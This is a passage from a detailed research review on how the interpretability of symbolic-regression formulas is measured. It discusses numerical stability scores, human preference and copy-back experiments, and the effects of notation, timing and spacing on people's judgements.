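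s² = 1 + the sum of (κ² × s²) over the node's inputs

Here s is the size of the accumulated error relative to a single rounding error. The 1 stands for the node's own rounding, and κ is the percentage by which the node's value changes when one input changes by 1%. Variables and constants have s = 1.

For the product 10000x, a 1% change in either factor changes the result by 1%, so s² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The same goes for 9999x. The subtraction does the damage. Its result is only x, so a 1% change in 10000x changes it by 10,000%, which makes κ 10,000 for the first product and −9,999 for the second:

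s² = 1 + (10,000² × 3) + (9,999² × 3) ≈ 600,000,000

This gives s ≈ 24,500. The criterion averages s² over the data, finds the node with the largest result and takes the base-10 logarithm of its s, which is about 4.4 here, so the user loses more than four significant digits. Plain x scores 0.

The score also depends on the data. For x/(y−1), it is about 0.3 if y is always 4 but 2.2 if y is always 1.01, because a tiny error in y causes a large percentage change in y−1 when y is close to 1.

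Yu and colleagues compared 133 known formulas, mostly from physics, with formulas that 17 symbolic regression programs found. The known formulas averaged below 1. Some programs, such as PySR, found formulas that were just as compact but averaged about 2. Yu and colleagues suggest that real laws tend to be stable because scientists originally checked them with crude tools, such as slide rules that gave three or four digits.

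In one example, two formulas each have 20 symbols and eight levels, and they fit the data almost equally well. One contains the sine of a sine of a cotangent. The other adds simpler terms, including an exponential, a square and a cosine. Counting symbols or levels can't separate the two, but most people would probably find the second easier to understand.

### What 108 volunteers preferred

To test whether people prefer stable formulas, Yu and colleagues made 172 pairs from formulas that programs had found for 19 problems with one or two input variables. The formulas in a pair differed by no more than two symbols in length and 0.02 in R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. But their stability scores differed by at least 2, so one magnified rounding errors at least a hundred times as much as the other.

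The 108 volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Each received ten random pairs of formulas and chose the more interpretable one in each pair, relying on their knowledge and intuition. They saw a plot of the data, a description of the dataset, and each formula's length and R², but not its stability score.

Yu and colleagues discarded responses that took less than 60 seconds, which left 870 comparisons according to the main text and 840 according to the appendix. The volunteers chose the more stable formula 69.8% of the time. The published margin of error, about three percentage points either way, is probably too narrow because each person judged several pairs and about five people judged each pair, so the answers weren't independent. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a preference this strong.

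A difference of at most two symbols can hardly explain it either. This is good evidence that people's judgements reflect something that a symbol count doesn't measure.

It is less clear that the volunteers were judging stability. They presumably didn't work out how rounding errors would grow, and may just have disliked seeing one sine inside another. The interpretability equation that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to survey answers in 2020 also gives lower scores to formulas with such nesting. Yu and colleagues chose pairs for their large gaps in stability, and many of those pairs may also have differed in nesting. Matching the pairs on nesting as well as length would help separate the two explanations.

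Yu and colleagues also gave the pairs to two language models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3, which chose the more stable formula 72.19% of the time. They regard this as independent support for the human results, but language models learn from text that people wrote and may just have learned human preferences from it. A similar overall percentage also doesn't show that the models and the volunteers made the same choices on the same pairs.

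### How much the raters agreed

If interpretability were a property of the formula alone, people who saw the same pair should usually choose the same formula. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. They found a kappa of 0.37, which they call fair. If chance agreement is 50%, two people who judged the same pair agreed about 68% of the time.

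This agreement is low, but higher than a uniform preference for stability would produce. If everyone had a 70% chance of choosing the more stable formula in every pair, two people would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and kappa would be 0.16. So probably either the volunteers shared other reasons for their choices, or the difference in stability was much easier to see in some pairs than in others.

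Averaging can also make up for a lot of disagreement. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, the average of five raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.75 if their individual agreement was 0.37. Averaging works well if the disagreement is mostly noise, but less well if different kinds of reader want different things.

There is some evidence that people in different fields prefer different forms of a formula. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people compared an equation for financial decisions with three simplified rules. Those who worked in finance or risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and forms based on points in 29%. For AI researchers, the figures were 18% and 72%. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, and a comprehension test would miss it because scores were close to perfect for every form.

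### One expert's trust in COVID-19 models

Yu and colleagues did not require their volunteers to be experts on the data behind a formula. SRBench++ comes closer to the ideal of asking someone who knows the field. It grew out of a 2022 competition between symbolic regression programs. In one part, the programs had to use daily COVID-19 data from New York state to find formulas that predicted cases, hospitalisations and deaths two weeks ahead.

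Dr Majumder, an infectious disease expert and co-author of the paper, then rated her agreement with "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. For each model, she saw the formula, plots of its predictions, its R² and simplicity scores, and the name of the program that found it.

de Franca and colleagues combined her rating with accuracy and simplicity, using a harmonic mean, which pulls the total down sharply if any one score is low. A program called uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21. The paper describes one of uDSR's winning formulas as a plausible and fairly simple linear model, with one term in which variables interact. PySR came sixth out of eight, though it had come second in the part of the competition that used artificial data and no expert.

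We can't tell from this how much difference the expert made, because the COVID-19 data posed a different problem from the artificial data and the published totals don't show her ratings separately. She could also see the accuracy and simplicity scores, so these may have affected the total twice, once directly and once through her ratings. Hiding the programs' names would have been an easy improvement, since an expert might trust a familiar program more.

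de Franca and colleagues are frank about the difficulties. Even an expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable, and her standard may shift as she works through the models. Comparing every model with every other would help, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. For the 25 scored formulas in the 2012 experiment, each person would have to make 300 comparisons instead of copying 25 formulas. An expert's ratings are also a snapshot. A researcher who invents a new program next year can calculate the size of its formulas at once, but can't easily get the same expert to rate them in the same frame of mind.

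### Learning what one user likes

If readers disagree, a search program could learn what a particular reader prefers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) built a system that does this during the search, described in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*. Every so often, the user sees two formulas and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A small neural network learns from these choices to predict which formulas the user would prefer, and the search favours formulas that are both accurate and likely to suit that user.

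Sixty-one engineering students tried it on data about house prices or credit risk, in runs of about ten minutes. Afterwards, they did a blind comparison of formulas from their own run with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used either the 2020 interpretability equation or size. Among the simpler formulas, the way the search had measured interpretability made little difference. Among the more complex ones, the students tended to prefer those from their own run, but on the credit data they slightly preferred those from the search that minimised size.

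Virgolin and colleagues also used each student's network to rank about 9,000 formulas. The average difference between two students' rankings was about 0.13, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the average for random rankings. This looks like much better agreement than Yu and colleagues found. But all the networks had first learned from the 2020 equation, so part of the similarity was there before the students made any choices. The screen also displayed each formula's size, which may have nudged everyone towards shorter formulas. Even so, some pairs of students had very different rankings.

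Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) got a disappointing result in a follow-up study, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*. They redesigned the system to work with other kinds of model, such as decision trees. The original network received six facts about each formula, including its size and number of operations. The new one received separate counts for every operator and variable, along with some facts about the tree's shape.

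Forty-two students used the new system and then took a similar blind test. On average, they preferred formulas from searches that used the 2020 equation or size instead of their feedback.

People's judgements may still be useful for guiding a search despite this result, because the network may never have learned them. The students barely reached 50 choices per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier study. In simulations with artificial users, Nadizar and colleagues had found that the network typically couldn't rank formulas well with fewer than 50 choices, and it often predicted the students' choices wrongly. The system did better with students who gave more feedback, though those students may also have taken the task more seriously.

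The simulations also showed that the accuracy of the formulas can depend on how the user defines interpretability. Nadizar and colleagues gave artificial users three different definitions and compared the accuracy of the resulting formulas. On new data, the definition made a reliable difference in seven out of ten comparisons. A user with an unusual idea of a clear formula might therefore have to accept a less accurate one or let the search run longer.

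### Judging without a definition

Real users don't usually define "interpretable", and researchers rarely define it for them. Virgolin and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined because they wanted each student's own view. They also didn't tell the students what the variables stood for, so nobody could judge whether a formula was a plausible account of house prices. Yu and colleagues let their volunteers rely on intuition, while the COVID-19 expert rated trust, which is different from interpretability. A person might trust a hard-to-read formula because its predictions match the data, or distrust a formula because they understand it perfectly.

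Rowan and Doostan found that researchers who search for equations usually leave their definition of interpretability implicit, and don't always agree on one. When two volunteers choose different formulas, they may disagree about the formulas, or one may want a formula that is easy to read while the other wants one that resembles a physical law. A narrower question would help, such as "Which formula would you find easier to explain to a colleague?" or "Which is more likely to hold outside this range of data?"

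Even if the question is clear, people can think they understand a formula when they don't. Someone who missed the cancellation in log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x) might still call it clear. None of the preference studies by Yu, Virgolin or Nadizar and their colleagues followed a choice with a question that had a right answer, so their results don't show how often this happened.

A formula can also be easy to grasp and badly wrong. Fall (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, describes a run in which PySR fitted noisy data from a quadratic curve, with x between −2 and 2. It selected exp(x−2.146)−1.808, which is short and looks easy to understand. But at x = 5 this formula gives 15.5, and the true value is 2.9. PySR had also found sin(0.167x+0.608)(x−3.148), which looks much stranger but gives 1.8. Someone who had to choose the more interpretable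 formula might well pick the exponential, and they would have to check what each formula does beyond the data to see the danger.

### An answer that can be wrong

A copy-back task has an advantage over a preference rating, which can't be marked wrong. If someone rates x/(y−1) as very easy and then writes x/y−1, the copy shows that they lost track of what the division applies to, which the rating alone would not have revealed. Collecting both, as Icke and Rosenberg did, lets researchers check one against the other.

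People could copy a formula correctly without considering whether it is plausible, though. They could copy 10000x − 9999x and never wonder why anyone would write it that way, or copy a medical formula in which a harmful drug appears to help and not question it.

Yu and colleagues' pairs would suit an experiment that used both methods. People could see each formula for ten seconds, write it down from memory, and then choose the more interpretable formula in the pair. Since the two are almost the same length, a large difference in copying accuracy would have to come from something other than length, such as structure or familiarity. If people copied both equally well but still preferred the more stable one, their judgement would reflect something that copying doesn't measure. The researchers would need to give partial credit, because in 2012 hardly anyone reproduced a formula of 16 or more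 nodes exactly.

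## Whether accuracy, time and perceived difficulty agree

In the 2012 experiment, formulas that more people copied correctly got lower difficulty ratings, with a correlation of −0.94 across the 25 scored formulas. (Icke reported it as 0.94, using failed copies instead of correct ones.) But length alone could produce a strong correlation, even if people had no idea how well they had copied anything, because a long formula is harder to remember and also looks harder. We therefore need to know why copies and ratings agree before using them to check each other.

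### How much of the agreement comes from length

Icke and Rosenberg published the size, median rating and number of correct copies for each formula, which is enough to check. Calculating from their table gives these correlations:

- Rating and correct copies: −0.938
- Size and correct copies: −0.925
- Size and rating: 0.892

Counting a formula's nodes therefore predicts how many people will copy it almost as well as their own ratings do.

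A partial correlation removes the effect of length. It measures whether formulas that seemed hard for their size were also hard to copy for their size. For an 11-node formula, straight lines fitted to all 25 formulas predict a rating of 0.53 and about nine correct copies. The sum of logarithms, log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x), was easier than that on both counts, with a rating of 0.375 and 12 correct copies. The difference of two fractions, ((t·x)/u)−((y−z)/x), was harder on both, with 0.625 and two. The partial correlation shows how consistently this happens:

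Partial correlation = (A − B × C) / √((1 − B²) × (1 − C²))

A is the correlation between rating and correct copies, B between size and rating, and C between size and correct copies.

1. The top is −0.938 − (0.892 × −0.925) = −0.938 + 0.825 = −0.113.
2. The bottom is √((1 − 0.892²) × (1 − 0.925²)) = √(0.204 × 0.144) = 0.171.
3. The result is −0.113 / 0.171 ≈ −0.66.

The 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is about −0.97 to −0.86 for the original correlation and −0.84 to −0.35 for the partial one. These intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the formulas as a random sample, but Icke and Rosenberg wrote them by hand. Length still seems to explain much of the agreement, but not all of it.

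A formula can also look hard because it has several divisions or deeply nested parentheses. If those features cause copying errors too, ratings and errors will agree among formulas of the same size. The rest of the agreement therefore doesn't have to come from people's sense of how well they remembered.

Very easy and very hard formulas also strengthen the correlation, because almost any sensible measure would separate log(x), which everyone copied, from a 17-node formula that nobody copied. Medium-sized formulas are harder to order correctly, so the table also shows the correlation without the extremes.

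| Formulas included | Number | Rating and correct copies | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| 8 or more nodes | 16 | −0.85 | −0.70 |
| 8 to 12 nodes | 12 | −0.75 | −0.61 |

The agreement weakens but survives. With only 12 formulas, though, the interval for the last figure runs from about −0.89 almost to zero.

### What medians and totals can't show

All these correlations compare formulas, so they don't show whether the people who failed to copy a formula were the ones who found it difficult. Suppose ten of 20 people copy a formula correctly and its median difficulty rating is 0.55. The published table would look the same if the ten who failed rated it 0.8 and the ten who succeeded rated it 0.3, or if all 20 rated it 0.55. It would even look the same if the ten who failed rated it 0.3, because they thought it was easy and didn't study it carefully,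 and the ten who succeeded rated it 0.8.

Icke and Rosenberg recorded a rating and a written copy for each of the 500 attempts, so the individual data could settle whether perceived difficulty agrees with accuracy. The best comparison would be among people who saw the same formula. For example, the data could show whether the eight people who failed on the sum of logarithms rated it harder than the 12 who succeeded. Length can't affect this comparison, because everyone saw the same 11 nodes. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the analysis should first subtract each person's average rating.

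The link between accuracy and subjective ratings is probably much weaker across people than across formulas. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI system's decisions, then rated how well they understood the system and how good its explanations were. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but none had an average correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. The correlations with accuracy were somewhat higher (0.28 to 0.43) among people who saw fully correct explanations.

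People who had seen the least accurate explanations got only 53% of their predictions right, when guessing would give 50%. Yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. They gave one set of ratings at the end, whereas the 2012 participants rated each formula while it was fresh in their minds, which should make it easier to notice a failure.

### Rating a formula after trying to write it

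People in the 2012 experiment almost certainly rated the formula after writing it. Icke and Rosenberg don't state the order, but they describe the task as studying, writing and rating the formula, and they timed how long people took to "write down and rate" it. A rating may therefore partly reflect a failure to copy the formula, which the copying score already counts.

The software didn't tell people whether their copies were correct, so they could only react to failures they noticed. Someone who wrote x/y−1 for x/(y−1) may have been satisfied with the copy. But people who leave half a formula blank know they failed, and long formulas probably produced many such failures.

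*Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* distinguishes the predictions people make about their memory while learning from the confidence ratings they give after answering. The 2012 rating resembles a confidence rating in its timing, but participants rated how easy the formula was to understand.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such judgments with a statistic called gamma. They take every pair of items in which the person remembered one and forgot the other, and count how often the person had given the remembered item the higher prediction. Gamma is 1 if this always happens and 0 if it happens half the time.

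*Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025) reviews research on how well people predict what they will remember. In one well-known experiment, the gamma correlation between predictions and later recall was 0.38 when people made predictions immediately after studying and 0.90 when they waited briefly. This means that, in pairs of one remembered and one forgotten item, the remembered item had the higher prediction about 69% of the time without a delay and 95% with one, leaving out ties. The usual explanation is that people who wait try to recall the item, and their success or failure is a very good clue to whether they will recall it later. Participants in a copy-back task get an even better clue, because they have just tried to write the whole formula.

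Judgments made before answering are also less accurate than those made afterward in other kinds of task. In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) had people work on anagrams and then decide whether a suggested word was the solution. Confidence always correlated with accuracy, but less strongly when people gave it before their answer. Earlier studies typically found the same pattern, according to Otomo and Kawachi (2026) in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*.

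People who judge their memory without first trying to recall the material have to rely on other cues, some of which mislead them. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which people expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although type size had almost no effect on their memory. People also underestimate the benefit of practice. In one study, recall rose from 55% to 85% over repeated rounds, but people's predictions rose only from 50% to 65%.

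In an experiment reported in *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues*, having to repeat the previous response clearly changed how difficult a task felt but had a barely detectable effect on performance. A reader's rating of a formula's difficulty could likewise depend on how long or unfamiliar the formula looks, whether or not those features make it harder to copy.

Asking people to rate each formula before writing it would keep failure from affecting the ratings, but it would also interfere with the copying. People would have to hold the formula in memory while choosing a rating, and Wei and colleagues report that making a judgment can improve some kinds of learning. A cleaner test would have a separate group see each formula for ten seconds and rate it without writing anything. If their ratings still predicted the first group's errors, the agreement couldn't come from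 people reacting to their own failures.

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) studied explanations of how to find a route in separate experiments. In one, people rated how helpful the explanations were, and in another, people navigated with them. Explanations that a computer model predicted would be more useful got higher ratings and led to shorter routes. So ratings and performance can agree even when people aren't rating their own attempts.

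### Why writing time showed so little

Median times in the 2012 experiment ranged from 15.39 to 26.05 seconds. Their correlation was only 0.13 with the ratings and 0.01 with the number of correct copies. With 25 formulas, the confidence interval for the correlation with the ratings is about −0.28 to 0.50, so a moderate link is still possible. The fastest formula, the sum of logarithms, and the slowest, (z/x)+((x/y)/(t/u)), both had 11 nodes.

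The recorded times were unlikely to reflect difficulty, because study time was fixed and a single clock covered both writing and rating. The median time for log(x) was 18.69 seconds. Writing its six characters can hardly have taken that long, so much of the time must have gone on choosing a rating or handling the tablet and software. This extra time would make differences in writing time hard to detect.

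If people also gave up early on hard formulas, as Icke and Rosenberg suggest, difficulty could lengthen some times and shorten others. The difference of two fractions and (z/x)+((x/y)/(t/u)) had the same size and median rating, 0.625. Only two people copied the difference of fractions correctly, and the median time was 17.44 seconds. Seven copied the other formula correctly, and the median time was 26.05 seconds.

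If this explanation is right, time should follow difficulty more closely for formulas that people can finish, and it does. The correlation between time and difficulty rating is 0.76 among the nine formulas with up to seven nodes, which nearly everyone copied correctly, and 0.21 among the 16 longer formulas. But nine formulas are very few, and time correlates just as strongly with size in this group (0.76), so people may just have taken longer to write more symbols.

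Total writing time is a poor measure of difficulty. A delay before the first stroke could mean that the person is trying to remember the formula, while a slow but steady copy could mean careful handwriting. The pauses between pen strokes that Cheng's group measured would help distinguish these cases. The software should also time the rating separately, starting when the scale appears.

### If people could study for as long as they liked

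If participants chose when to hide the formula, as they did in earlier work by Awde and his co-authors, their viewing time would show how long they thought they needed to study it. In that earlier work, viewing time rose with complexity.

Research on word pairs shows how much a time limit can conceal. In *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*, Wang, Qin and Jiang (2016) had 120 students learn pairs that were easy (such as moon and star), moderately difficult or difficult. The students saw three pairs at a time and chose how long to spend on each. The table gives average study times for students who saw the easy pair on the left, and the share of pairs they later recalled.

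| Pair | Study time, 5-second limit | Study time, no limit | Recalled, 5-second limit | Recalled, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.33 s | 4.87 s | 36% | 66% |
| Moderately difficult | 1.50 s | 7.87 s | 19% | 54% |
| Difficult | 1.54 s | 9.60 s | 5% | 26% |

Without a time limit, the students spent about twice as long on difficult pairs as on easy ones. With five seconds for all three pairs, the difference almost disappeared. The recall scores show that some pairs were harder than others, which a reader could miss by looking only at the times from the limited condition.

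Wang and colleagues also cite a review of 46 experimental comparisons, in which people spent the most time on the hardest items in 80% of cases. But study time doesn't always increase with difficulty. When the difficult pair was on the left, students with no time limit spent longest on the moderately difficult pair (16.36 seconds, against 14.43 for the difficult one).

Extra study doesn't guarantee success either. The students recalled only 26% of the difficult pairs, even though they studied those the longest. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* uses the term "labor-in-vain" for when people study some items longer but don't remember them better. A long study time for a formula could mean that the reader is working out its structure or that they are repeating the symbols without making progress, so researchers would still need to check the copies.

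Researchers would also have to decide how to treat the times of people who fail. Suppose one person studies a formula for 12 seconds and copies it correctly, another does so after 15 seconds, and a third gives up after 8 seconds and gets it wrong. The average for all three is 11.7 seconds, which makes the formula look easier because someone gave up. Leaving that person out gives 13.5 seconds but discards the clearest sign of difficulty. Feitelson describes the better option of treating the third time as incomplete. We know only that this person would have needed more than 8 seconds, and standard statistical methods can use that information.

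Feitelson also warns against combining time and accuracy into one score without checking that they measure the same thing. In an experiment by Ajami and colleagues, programmers took slightly longer to understand loops that counted down, but made more errors on loops that started or ended in an unusual place. Feitelson reports that they interpreted time as reflecting difficulty and errors as reflecting surprise. Time and accuracy could also disagree for formulas. Readers might slow down for a long but regular sum, then copy e raised to the power −2·x quickly and leave out the minus sign.

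### Time, errors and ratings in program code

Researchers have much more data on how people understand computer programs, and the measures often disagree there too. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled ten studies with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code and compared the results with Cognitive Complexity, a score calculated from the code alone. Each loop or condition adds one point, plus one for every level of nesting, so a loop inside another loop adds two. The table gives the average correlation between this score and each human measure.

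| Human measure | Studies | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rating of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People took longer on complex code and rated it somewhat harder, but made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people may have compensated for the difficulty by working more slowly until they were confident of their answer.

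The 2012 results were almost the reverse, with large differences in accuracy and no useful differences in time. Time limits could explain both sets of results, because they may largely determine which measure looks informative. People who can keep looking at a piece of code can take longer to avoid errors, so difficulty shows up mainly in their times. They can't do this when they see a formula for only ten seconds, so difficulty shows up in their errors instead.

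The pooled studies don't directly show whether time, accuracy and ratings agree, because Muñoz Barón and colleagues compared each with the complexity score. Each average also came from a different set of studies. The wide ranges suggest that the choice of code and questions matters a lot.

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared the measures on the same code. Five professional software engineers ranked eight short Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and revised their rankings over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. Then 44 students read the same methods, answered questions about them and rated their difficulty. The researchers calculated 14 measures from the students' results and checked how well each one reproduced the experts' ranking. These are some of the correlations:

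| Measure from students | Correlation with experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to work out the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary of what the code does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how difficult the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how difficult the code was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

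These are rank correlations, which depend only on order. Eight methods make 28 pairs. A correlation of 0.86 means the students' times put about 26 of those pairs in the same order as the experts, and a correlation of 0.50 means about 21.

Time was most informative when people had to work something out. Reading time alone was no more informative than their ratings of the code, so free study time in a copy-back task might be less useful than the time people take to answer a question about the formula. The poor results for syntax also call for caution, because people can answer a syntax question by finding the right symbols. But Arvan and colleagues kept the code visible to avoid testing memory, and didn't include a recall task.

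Eight methods are a small sample, and most of the 14 correlations, including the one for ratings of the code, weren't statistically significant. The experts' ranking was also a judgment of difficulty, so the study shows which student measures agree with experienced engineers who have discussed the code, and those engineers could share a mistaken idea of what makes it hard. Arvan and colleagues repeated the analysis for each student separately. The measures ranked in much the same order, but the correlations were lower and more variable, which is another reason to expect the 2012 correlation of −0.94 to shrink when calculated for individual people.

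### Ratings depend on the task people have just done

Icke and Rosenberg asked how easy each formula was to understand or interpret, but compared the answers with how well people remembered it. People seem to be worse at judging their understanding than their memory. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that in research on ordinary texts, the gamma correlation between people's judgments of their own comprehension and their test results averages only about 0.25 to 0.27. So the close match between ratings and copies doesn't show that the ratings would match a test of understanding. People who have just struggled to remember a formula may rate how hard it was to remember, even when asked how easy it was to understand.

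Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) show in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* how much the task can affect people's opinions. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

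In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct fat content of meals and an AI's explanation, and had to predict what the AI would decide. The explanation either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. People were right 64% of the time with either kind, but 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

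The people who judged the meals themselves also preferred seeing ingredients, although this protected them less well from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time if they saw ingredients and 63% if they saw similar meals. Their accuracy did not differ reliably when the AI was right, or overall. Satisfaction can be misleading for other reasons too. For example, the online workers in Lage and colleagues' study may have been happier with rules they could get through quickly.

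Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People judging the meals could ignore the explanation and follow the recommendation. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

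The same kind of reversal could occur with formulas. After viewing the formulas for ten seconds and trying to copy them, people may well prefer the sum of logarithms to the sum of five letters with decimal weights, because the logarithms are easier to remember. If they spent a few minutes calculating outputs with both formulas in view, they might prefer the weighted sum, which needs only multiplication and addition.

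## How notation, display and scoring change the result

In the 2012 experiment, 11 of the 20 participants correctly copied ((x·y)−z)/(t−u). A textbook would print this as a fraction, with xy−z above the line and t−u below it, so the reader would have about half as many symbols to remember. A copying score therefore depends partly on how researchers display the formula, how participants enter their answers and how those answers are scored.

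### Why the formulas had slashes

Icke and Rosenberg wrote division with slashes because they thought a stacked fraction would give readers a visual cue that addition, subtraction and multiplication don't provide, giving formulas with division an unfair advantage. But a formula written on one line needs parentheses to show the grouping that a fraction bar would have shown.

| Version of the formula | Marks |
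|---|---|
| ((x·y)−z)/(t−u), as in the experiment | 15 |
| (x·y−z)/(t−u), without the unnecessary parentheses | 13 |
| (xy−z)/(t−u), also without the multiplication sign | 12 |
| xy−z over t−u, as a stacked fraction | 8 |

Only four of the seven extra marks, the two pairs of parentheses around the top and bottom of the fraction, are there because of the slash. The parentheses around x·y are unnecessary in any layout, since multiplication comes before subtraction.

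Counting marks probably exaggerates the difference in memory load. Someone who remembers the formula as "xy minus z, all over t minus u" doesn't have to memorise each parenthesis. But they still have to write the parentheses in the right places, and leaving out the last pair gives ((x·y)−z)/t−u, a different formula.

The published results only loosely fit the idea that slashes made division harder. Of the 11 formulas with 9 to 12 nodes, the five without division averaged 9.8 correct copies and the six with division averaged 7.7. But the formulas also differ in many other ways, and those with division ranged widely, from 2 to 11 correct copies.

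The display also wasn't equally linear for every operation. Judging by the published table, exponents stayed raised and root signs kept the bar that shows how far they extend. The formula e raised to the square root of log(t²) has seven marks in this layout, counting "log" as one, but 13 when typed on one line as e^(√(log(t^2))). Nineteen people copied it correctly, perhaps partly because it kept the kind of visual cues that division had lost.

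Some formulas also had more unnecessary parentheses than others. The sum of five products, (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z), has 29 characters, ten of which are unnecessary parentheses. The weighted sum, 0.1·t+0.5·u+…+0.3·x, also has 29 characters when written out in full, but no parentheses. Without its parentheses, the sum of products would have 19 characters, and more than two people might have copied it.

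### How people read a formula on one line

Eye-tracking experiments found that experienced readers scan a formula from left to right and top to bottom, guided by its structure. They look longer at the last symbol in a group, much as readers of prose pause at the end of a clause. With a stacked fraction, such a reader would finish xy−z before moving down to t−u. The order is the same with a slash, but the reader sees two opening parentheses before the first letter and has to work out where each one closes.

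Eye movements also depend on the task. When people judged whether two expressions were equivalent, their gaze followed the algebraic structure, but their eyes moved differently when they only had to find letters in the same expressions. Someone preparing to copy a formula needs to know where every letter goes, but the structure can also help, so it is hard to guess which pattern their eyes would follow.

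Skilled readers can do some of the grouping themselves. In *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations*, people looked at expressions such as w+a×c+f, with equal gaps between the symbols. After three seconds, two neighbouring letters turned red or blue, and people said whether the colours matched. The 78 people who had passed a short test on the order of operations did better when the letters were on either side of a multiplication sign, like a and c. The 46 who had failed it did better when the letters were on either side of a plus sign. Both differences were small, with accuracy of about 97% against 96%.

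Skill can also make readers more sensitive to layout, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a one-line display matters less to people who are good at algebra. *Perceiving Precedence* (Bye, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding that 12-year-olds relied more on the spacing between symbols than eight-year-olds did, and made more errors when the spacing was misleading.

### Experiments with misleading spacing

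In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) measured how much spacing can matter. They showed undergraduates 240 equations with the same letters on both sides, such as a+b×c+d = a+c×b+d, and asked whether the two sides were always equal. Some equations had the symbols around the multiplication signs close together, which fits the order of operations. Others had the symbols around the plus signs close together, roughly like a+b  ×  c+d. The rest were evenly spaced.

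For half of the equations, the right answer depended on multiplying before adding. The example above is true, but would be false if addition came first. On these equations, people were right 93.7% of the time with helpful spacing and about 55% of the time with misleading spacing, when guessing would give 50%. On the other equations, where either order gave the same answer, spacing made a difference of only two percentage points. So the misleading spacing changed which symbols people grouped together, rather than only making the equations harder to read.

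Of the 44 people in the analysis, 43 did better with helpful spacing on the equations where the order of operations mattered. The instructions had reminded them of that order, and they saw after every answer whether it was right. Landy and Goldstone also found a similar effect when they drew ovals around groups of symbols and left the spacing unchanged.

But their gaps were much larger than those in a normal book. In *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues (2026) used smaller gaps and asked 201 adults to calculate expressions such as 3×4+8, choosing from four answers. One wrong answer was always the result of doing the operations in the wrong order (36 in this case). People were faster and more accurate when the spacing matched the order of operations.

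*Spatial Biases in Arithmetic* (Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster on the same experiment, shows that a minority of participants produced the effect on accuracy. When the researchers excluded 25 people who had scored below 25% in at least one condition, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but people were still slower with misleading spacing. Most adults therefore seem able to overcome a misleading layout if they have time.

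Copy-back tasks limit how long people can look at a formula. If someone has ten seconds and spends an extra two working out which symbols belong together, they have eight left to memorise the formula. A layout that only slows people down in ordinary reading could therefore cause errors in copying.

Spacing affects accuracy in some experiments but not others. In *Spacing Out! Manipulating Spatial Features in Mathematical Expressions Affects Performance*, Harrison, Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 2,152 school students to different kinds of spacing, and those who got misleading spacing made more errors. But when 174 undergraduates at a selective American university simplified similar expressions online, spacing made no difference to their overall accuracy. The problems may have been too easy for them.

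These experiments also kept the expressions on the screen and asked people to judge or calculate them. A person can copy a+b×c+d perfectly while believing the addition comes first, so misleading spacing may do less harm to copying than to calculation. It would still affect copying if it led people to split the formula into pieces that are harder to remember. Icke and Rosenberg don't report the spacing they used.

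### Helpful parentheses that people have to remember

Unnecessary parentheses can help readers in the same way as spacing. In *Mathematics Presentation Matters*, Egorova, Ngo and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates short calculations, half of which had unnecessary parentheses, as in 8+(5/1)−4. The students answered about 0.27 seconds faster on average when the parentheses were there, out of roughly five seconds, with no reliable difference in accuracy.

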